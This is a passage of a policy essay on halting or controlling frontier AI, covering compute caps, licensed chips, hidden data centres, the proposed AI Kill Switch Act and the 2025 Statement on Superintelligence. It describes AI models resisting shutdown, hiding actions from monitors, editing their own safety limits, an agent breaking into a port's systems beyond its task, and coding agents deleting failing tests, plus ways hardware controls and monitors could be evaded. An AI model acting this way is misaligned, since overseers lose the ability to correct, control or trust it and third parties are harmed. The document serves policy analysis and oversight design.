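| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
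| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict enough that the agreement would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found four that set a ceiling on training. The ceilings varied a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. All of these numbers are guesses, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the computing power used to train it.

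The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips, training spread across many sites, and ways to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They admit that inspectors might miss a small team exploring an unusual approach. They cite as precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

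If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. Someone might support every inspection in the draft but refuse to sign it because of that provision.

### How much 16 chips can do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at half that speed perform 8 × 10¹⁵. They would reach 10²² operations in 10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues give about one week and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

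Anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model but would need years to train a prohibited one from scratch. The ceiling does less to stop people from improving existing models. Someone with 16 chips could download a capable model and pass the 10²³ limit on further training in under five months, or in about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the ceiling might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double these times.

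A cheater might also spread the work across several sets of 16 chips in different places. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to find out that the chips were working together.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Governments would need fewer inspectors if they could control chips remotely. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed adding a security module to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's low-level software was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. Software companies already disable programs in a similar way when a subscription expires.

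*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes another version, in which each licence gives a chip a budget of operations. The chip counts its operations, and when the budget runs out it stops or slows down until the owner obtains a new licence. An H100 running at 50% of its top speed would use up a budget of 10²¹ operations in about 23 days, so a regulator could stop every licensed chip within a few weeks by refusing renewals. But 1,000 of these chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations before any needed a renewal. The regulator would have to issue smaller budgets or know which chips were working together.

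*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more versatile design, in which a separate processor on the device would prove what the chip had done or guarantee what it would do in future. Two governments could then verify compliance with a rule without seeing each other's data.

Many chips already have some of the necessary features. iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers didn't design these features to resist a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could make them secure enough with 18 months to four years of work. Almost two years later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the work would take another two to five years. Manufacturers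 would then have to replace existing chips, which might take four years, or retrofit them, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two. On these estimates, secure chips would be in place around the end of 2028 at the earliest, after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence.

Governments could try licences sooner by updating the firmware on existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this approach very unlikely to be secure against states, though it might work alongside security cameras that would reveal tampering. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking separately for permission, so that an attacker could not defeat the system at a single point.

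The chips themselves are also hard to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that most high-performance chips seem not to have been tested by leading outside security experts, and that a flaw found later could mean replacing millions of them. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single technique adequately protects a chip from tampering during design or manufacture. A Chinese official would therefore have good reason to doubt an American assurance that a chip contained only the agreed controls. For the next few years, a halt would depend mostly on inspectors and power cuts.

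### Better algorithms and hidden data centres

Limits on computing power become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 H100 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-FLOP models in about five months after two years of progress, and in 18 days after four. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven.

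The restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in the computing power needed. At threefold progress a year, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. If the restrictions reduced progress to 30% a year, the same fall would take more than 17 years. Without them, the technical body would have to keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both difficult and morally undesirable. Anyone who wants a halt lasting decades therefore has to defend the research restrictions, which moderates will find one of the hardest parts to accept.

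Developers can also make a model more capable after training by having it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that, with enough extra inference, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. Existing thresholds don't account for this extra inference, and MIRI's draft doesn't limit it either. Scher and colleagues thought the omission tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Today's models are considerably more capable. If they can do substantial AI research, a halt would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues warn would require more intrusive monitoring.

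Secret data centres are a more immediate problem, because the draft's ceiling of 16 chips is far below what anyone can reliably detect. The table combines the chip speeds used above with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings about sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | How easy it is to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 23 days |
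| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot its cooling equipment | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | Its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than a month, but would need six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's disclosure law starts to apply. A halt could still work despite some small secret sites if building superintelligence takes a lot of computing power, but nobody knows how much it takes, and better algorithms would reduce the amount.

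A determined government could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know more. If governments tracked every new chip, the number of untraced chips would stop growing, and those chips would gradually wear out.

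The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country suspected of cheating has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. It allows at most 20 a year in each country, while the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres big enough for 100 H100s, so inspectors could follow up tips from spies or whistleblowers but couldn't search at random. The Executive Council also has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence service, but the veto power seems a serious weakness in an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

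### Abuse, false alarms and the pressure to use it

Much of the system needed to halt AI development could also serve a dictator. A government could use a register of chips and researchers to monitor its opponents, and it could refuse to license their computers. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries more of this risk than their plan, because they expect that perhaps one to ten people would be the first to control an aligned superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power.

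This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is a weaker defence of building an off switch in advance, because the register and the licences would exist even if development were never halted. A moderate who expects governments to supervise careful development will compare these measures with that future rather than with a race that ends in one company ruling the world.

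Requiring several countries to approve licences could reduce the danger by preventing any single government from switching off another's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes another option, a licensing system that would let an outside authority see how owners use chips but not stop them. Moderates might prefer that version, but it would be of little use in an emergency. An off switch would also need protection from hackers, and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down its competitors. Barnett and Scher list both kinds of security as unsolved research questions.

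They also ask how many false alarms would be acceptable. In the earlier worked example, a moderate stopped favouring preparation once false alarms occurred in more than about 8% of the worlds where alignment would have succeeded, because each one caused a halt that lost 200 units. Barnett and Scher suggest an off switch could have several levels. Suppose an alarm first triggered a short pause that lost only 20 units, and governments extended it to a full halt only if investigators confirmed the danger. If the investigators were always right, the moderate could tolerate false alarms in up to 78% of those worlds. Real investigators would make mistakes, and a misaligned model might deceive them, but the example shows why moderates should care a lot about how easily governments could end a halt.

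MIRI's draft would make the halt hard to end. The United States and China would both have to agree to raise a training limit, so either could keep the halt in place. But the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. A country that wanted to resume training would have to give 12 months' notice, then cooperate while the others made sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A pessimist would consider these sensible precautions, while a moderate might see them as leaving no way to restart development.

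Officials might also feel pressure to use a capacity they had spent years building, if only to justify its budget or avoid blame for missing a warning. But they would face pressure not to use it too. Barnett and Scher point out that AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, right up to the point where development has to stop. Countries that banned ozone-depleting chemicals gave up much less. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger, which is a reason to agree on the conditions for a halt before anyone needs one.

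### What moderates support without a halt

CNAS proposed its licences mainly to enforce export controls, not as a step towards a moratorium. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired. CNAS thought this would let American companies sell chips more widely, and recommended giving chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they added the security features. It also stated the off switch argument's fourth premise in its own terms, writing that once the features were in the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately".

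But CNAS is selective about which hardware controls it supports. Its 2024 report ruled out secret monitoring and "back doors", and CNAS (2024) warned in December that these controls include "both desirable and undesirable possibilities".

Interest in verification also goes well beyond MIRI. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of the flexible guarantees in *Interim Report*. Two of the four researchers worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Yoshua Bengio's website hosts the report. ARIA also commissioned the later work by Aarne and Petrie.

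| Component | Use without a halt | Supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip tracking | Catching smugglers | CNAS, sponsors of the Chip Security Act |
| Operating licences | Disabling smuggled chips | CNAS |
| Proof of what a chip has done | Reporting large training runs, verifying narrower agreements | CNAS, Aarne and Petrie |
| Whistleblower protection and expert officials | Ordinary regulation | Winter and Bullock |
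| Plans for an international slowdown | Spreading rapid progress over several years | Todd |

Todd goes furthest by explicitly supporting an off switch, while Winter and Bullock stop short of a ban or new emergency powers. The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the 16-chip limit and the research restrictions are much harder to justify without a halt, because they would stop the careful development that moderates hope for.

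MIRI expects countries to adopt its agreement in stages. It suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They could then set up direct lines between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits on training while testing inspection methods together, and finally turn the results into a binding agreement. Moderates could support nearly everything before that last step, and the two governments would learn whether inspections work before they had to rely on them. But each stage would take time, and if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters by the time the limits took effect.

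## Government power to shut down a dangerous model

A government does not need a treaty or a register of the world's chips to order one company to switch off one model. Unlike the wider off switch, this power is meant for an emergency with a particular system. The US government has already improvised it once.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

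The department had used export control law, which Congress wrote for goods and technology going abroad. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, drew the same lesson. He wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that officials had no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

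### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

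The revenue test may have a drafting flaw. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and the department could not order its shutdown until January 2028. A court might read the clause as covering all of a company's frontier models together, or the department could fix the definition.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or only some of them, and shut it down. They would report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count, and only if they happen outside structured testing:

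- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

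The bill's examples of loss of control include a model disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill does not set a minimum level of harm.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance and report to Congress.

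A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million for other violations. If it earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, or $20 million a day, it could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The attorney general could also seek a court order, and that threat would probably matter more than the fines.

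Lieu's announcement claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June shutdown and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's text fits neither case well. Nobody had shown that Fable 5 had caused an incident, only that users could get around its safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could argue that the activity no longer counts as a test once the agents reach someone else's computers, but the company would have a good case against the order.

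At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it. The bill may have a better chance in the new session, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own shutdown bill in September, but that senators from both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

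### How a company switches off a model

A frontier model runs as many copies on many servers, each with the weights in its memory. The company running it can halt the model within moments by no longer passing users' requests to those servers. It can also revoke the digital keys that customers' software uses to reach the model, or cut the power. Companies can also act on a smaller scale. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the passwords and permissions an agent needs.

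Shutting down a model is harder when cloud companies host it for their own customers, as they often do. The developer has to ask each host to stop, or have the technical means to stop those copies itself. Under the bill, a cloud company that earned enough from the model could receive its own shutdown order, but a small reseller could not.

A model might also resist being shut down. The International Center for Law & Economics' *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the staff, a scenario the article likens to science fiction. Staff at the data centre could still cut the power if they knew where every copy was running. The bill would require companies to have a switch but not to practise using it, though the department's rules could require drills.

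These powers don't work once somebody else has the weights. If a developer has published them, anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't disable those copies by stopping its servers or closing accounts. The same is true of stolen weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so someone could run a stolen copy on hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so even that much stricter regime might miss the copy.

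The bill lets DHS consider how companies distribute their weights when it updates the definitions, but DHS's orders bind only the company responsible for the incident. An order could stop that company from offering the model, but every downloaded copy could keep running. Better security against theft would therefore do more than a shutdown law to address copies outside the company's control.

### An agent on someone else's systems

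Suppose a freight company uses an agent to rebook delayed shipments. The agent runs on a covered model. When a port's booking system rejects its requests, the agent finds a leaked password, breaks in and moves the company's shipments up the queue.

The developer's monitoring might catch the agent first. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time, 12 sometimes and 20 never, so its detection rate was between 23% and 47%. Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, and a clumsy agent would be easier to spot. But suppose the monitoring misses this agent, and the port's security staff notice strange logins on Tuesday morning. By noon they have traced the logins to the freight company and the developer.

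The developer's staff can suspend the freight company's account without asking any official. This stops the agent, because each step it takes requires a response from the model. Any ordinary programs the agent has left on the port's computers keep running, and the port still has to find them and reset its passwords.

If the agent has also stolen keys from hundreds of the developer's other customers and can switch between them, the developer can no longer tell the agent's requests from legitimate ones. Stopping the model for everyone would certainly end the attack, but it would cost the developer millions of dollars a day. Managers may therefore hesitate, and a government order could make a difference.

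DHS might not know about the break-in yet, since the company has 15 days to report it, but the port could call the department directly. The Secretary could easily determine that a loss of control had occurred, because nobody intended the agent to break into a port. The Secretary could then choose among several orders.

| Order | Effect on the agent | What customers lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend the accounts it uses | Stops it only if the developer finds them all | Service for the freight company and the customers with stolen keys |
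| Disable the model's ability to operate other computers | Stops further break-ins | Every customer's agents, but not writing or summarising |
| Return to an earlier version | Stops it only if the earlier version won't carry on with the attack | Newer features, and any software that depends on them |
| Shut the model down | Stops it unless the weights have leaked | Everything built on the model |

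A hospital might use the same model to write up consultations and to flag dangerous combinations of drugs. After a full shutdown, doctors could type their own notes, but a patient might be hurt if pharmacists had come to rely on the drug warnings. The hospital might not know it depended on the model. A lawyer told TechTarget that companies, especially larger ones, don't always know when suppliers turn on AI features in their products.

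The bill requires DHS to consider backup systems and disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate only to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary would have no explicit duty to consider what the hospital would lose. If the developer objected, the model could be off for a week before the Secretary had to answer.

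### Who supports the bill

The bill's supporters have very different hopes for it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. He called the bill a great step in the right direction but said that "more work is needed" on the risk of extinction. In the same announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers with good controls would ship products sooner. If Beall is right, the bill could speed up the development that ControlAI wants to stop.

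The Future of Life Institute backed the bill on national security grounds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a commonsense safeguard. Lieu's office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down, though that result does not measure support for letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

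Moderates are less united. Todd lists shutting down a model as one possible response when it crosses a red line, while Winter and Bullock deliberately left new emergency powers out of their programme.

No AI developer appears on Lieu's list of supporters. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the day of the announcement, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The company is building its own shutdown mechanisms, and told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Silicon Valley generally argues that any slowdown imposed on American developers would benefit Chinese ones, according to The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch*. This worry is reasonable for a long halt, but much less so for taking one malfunctioning model offline for a few days.

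### Who decides, what stops and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches without having settled who may use them, what they would shut off or when using them is justified. Lieu and Moran's text answers all three questions, but each answer has problems.

The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to order a shutdown. The Secretary has to consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and all three serve the president. Supporters can argue that a committee would be too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into computers, and that the company can go to court afterwards. A judge could approve an order before it took effect, as with search warrants, but this would delay the shutdown by hours.

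DHS's shutdown power is narrower than its name suggests. It doesn't clearly cover a model that a company uses only internally, the case that worries pessimists most. The listed actions all concern running a model or giving people access to it. Because an order "may include" those actions, a bold official might also try to stop the training of a successor, but a court might well disagree.

The standard for issuing an order is too easy to meet when a model is in ordinary use. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and today's models often do this sort of thing. The standard is also nearly impossible to meet in a laboratory. If a developer discovered during testing that a model already on sale could do something terrible, the Secretary would still have to wait for an incident. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick,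 2026) argued that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The bill is a fair example, because it responds to a breach during testing by exempting tests.

Other critics worry about security. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware with a built-in way for officials to listen in, and critics feared that others would get in too. The comparison only partly fits, because under this bill the company would operate the switch on the government's orders. But an attacker who took over the company's controls could still cut off every hospital that used the model.

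### The risk of political misuse

Suppose a president dislikes what a popular model tells voters before an election. Officials find an agent that ignored an instruction, declare a loss of control and order the model offline. The company could ask a court to suspend the order, but the bill gives the court no deadline, so the election might be over before the court ruled.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic has already given people reason to worry that a government could abuse the power to shut down models. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* The ruling also shows that courts can restrain such abuses.

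Lieu's best reply is that officials already have a cruder power under export control law, which they used in June without thresholds or graduated options. A law with defined incidents, a report to Congress and a route to court looks safer. But the bill doesn't limit export control law, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one.

Congress could reduce the danger by making orders expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them, and by requiring actual or imminent serious harm before DHS could declare a loss of control. In the earlier example, a moderate could tolerate many more false alarms if each caused only a short pause. A pessimist could accept the expiry date if officials could renew an order while they investigated. The harm requirement would worry a pessimist more, because the first serious harm from a sufficiently capable model might be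 irreversible. Pessimists would also want the power to cover tests and internal use. This would let officials intervene before a dangerous model reached the public, but it would also let them into companies' laboratories, where outsiders would find it hardest to tell an emergency from a pretext.

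## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligent AI before anyone builds it, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. A short preamble lists the signatories' worries, from economic obsolescence to extinction. The statement has no enforcement clause, deadline or list of forbidden acts.

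### What each phrase leaves open

The statement doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition or what the penalty for breaking it would be. Either a national law or a treaty like MIRI's draft agreement would fit the wording. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". His comment appears in the launch announcement, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

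"Development" could begin when a company trains a system that it expects to be superintelligent, or years earlier, with the research that makes such a system possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, interprets the statement narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. Under this reading, companies could keep building ordinary AI. But someone would have to estimate that chance for each project, and pessimists and moderates would often give very different estimates.

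The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch announcement instead said "most cognitive tasks", a definition that a much weaker system could meet. Officials could test whether a system met either definition only after a company had built it, which is too late for a ban on development. They would need an earlier indicator, such as the computing power used in training, which is an unreliable guide to a system's abilities.

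The phrase "broad scientific consensus" doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the other 62% put it lower. If a future survey found the same split about a specific plan, some moderates might call it a consensus, but pessimists wouldn't. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which requires confidence in the developer as well as the method.

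Public buy-in is just as hard to define, since it could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or a favourable opinion poll, in one country or in all of them. In the American poll that accompanied the statement, 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless some of them changed their minds, support in the United States could never exceed 70%. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected the ban would last more or less forever.

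### A company that automates its own research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. The company disclosed in its filing to sell shares that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Anthropic also warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

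Claude isn't a superintelligence, because it doesn't outperform all humans at essentially everything. Whether Anthropic is *developing* one depends on what the automation leads to. Someone who expects superintelligence within months would say that the prohibition already applies, while someone who expects several years of successive models, each of which people can test before building the next, would say that it doesn't apply yet. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that companies must pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", which is compatible with both views.

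The institute has since made separate demands about recursive self-improvement. In *Statement*, Brakel (2026), the institute's director of policy, urged countries to press companies to limit it immediately, until researchers have made it safe. In November, the institute's co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed a new statement condemning Anthropic, and Aguirre called on the company to stop the drive for self-improvement and to push for binding laws on its competitors. The institute would have had less need for these demands if the 2025 statement had clearly covered the practice.

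### A model that is superhuman only at mathematics

The words "essentially all" exclude from the statement's scope a model that can prove theorems beyond any mathematician but is worse than an experienced manager at running a company. Jeffrey Ladish, who signed, emphasised that the statement concerns AI that can outthink humans at persuasion, hacking, research and politics, not only at mathematics and coding.

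A model with more varied abilities is harder to classify. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described one in a podcast debate with Tegmark, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. It was also speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers Tegmark feared.

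Ball's system is probably not superintelligent under the preamble's definition, because he doesn't claim that it is better than people at persuasion or strategy, but it might be under the announcement's definition. Like Anthropic's automation, it might also help build a superintelligence by speeding up AI research, even if it isn't one itself. Anyone turning the statement into law would have to decide whether to allow Ball's system.

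### How the statement differs from the two letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In a post excerpted on the index page *Nate Soares*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that 30,000 people had signed, including Bengio, Soares and Elon Musk. According to a book passage quoted in *williamkiely's Shortform*, Yudkowsky refused to sign because he wanted governments to ban frontier development outright.

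Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat possible human extinction from AI as a global priority, along with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that experts can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to overcome this. The statement didn't call for any particular law. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, contrasted its brevity with the March letter's call for a moratorium.

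| | March 2023 letter | May 2023 statement | October 2025 statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Pause training | Treat extinction as a global priority | Prohibit development |
| Systems affected | Anything more powerful than GPT-4 | None in particular | Superintelligence |
| When it could end | After six months or more | Not applicable | When scientists and the public agree |
| Some of the signatories | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Soares | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Bengio, Hinton | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Soares |

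The 2025 statement is stricter than the March letter in that its ban has no fixed end, but the ban could leave every existing product alone. Mowshowitz points out that the statement's loudest critics mostly don't expect superintelligence within a few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI companies during that time. He declined to sign the March letter and now regrets having welcomed it, because opponents have since used it to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

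### Who signed, and which AI executives did not

The 2025 signatories were unusually varied. Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice both signed. Other signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, a papal adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

However, no top executive of the major companies racing towards superintelligence signed, according to Particle News' *Hundreds sign cross-spectrum call to prohibit superintelligent AI development*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did sign. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not, though all three had signed the extinction statement. Musk, who runs xAI, had signed the March 2023 letter but not this one. Signing the 2025 statement meant supporting a prohibition on what several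 of these companies are trying to build, while executives could sign the extinction statement without changing their plans.

The host of Cognitive Revolution reports one exception, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai). His signature is welcome if he meant it, but Z.ai is one of the companies with no listed safety framework, which also shows that signing the statement requires little of a signatory.

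Western executives later signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Its single sentence asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but it doesn't commit the signatories to slowing down at any particular point. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. It also quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". Notebookcheck lists DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as another signatory.

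### How many people signed

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute was advertising more than 15,000. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. On 26 July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

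A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had shown 134,015 beside the statement in its list of open letters. The two totals can't both be right if they count the same thing, so the lower one is safer to quote. If the lower total is correct, most people signed soon after the launch. The institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, but even an accurate count measures only how many people chose to sign, so a random sample is better evidence of what the public thinks.

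### What the poll measured

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results of the poll that the institute released with the statement. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

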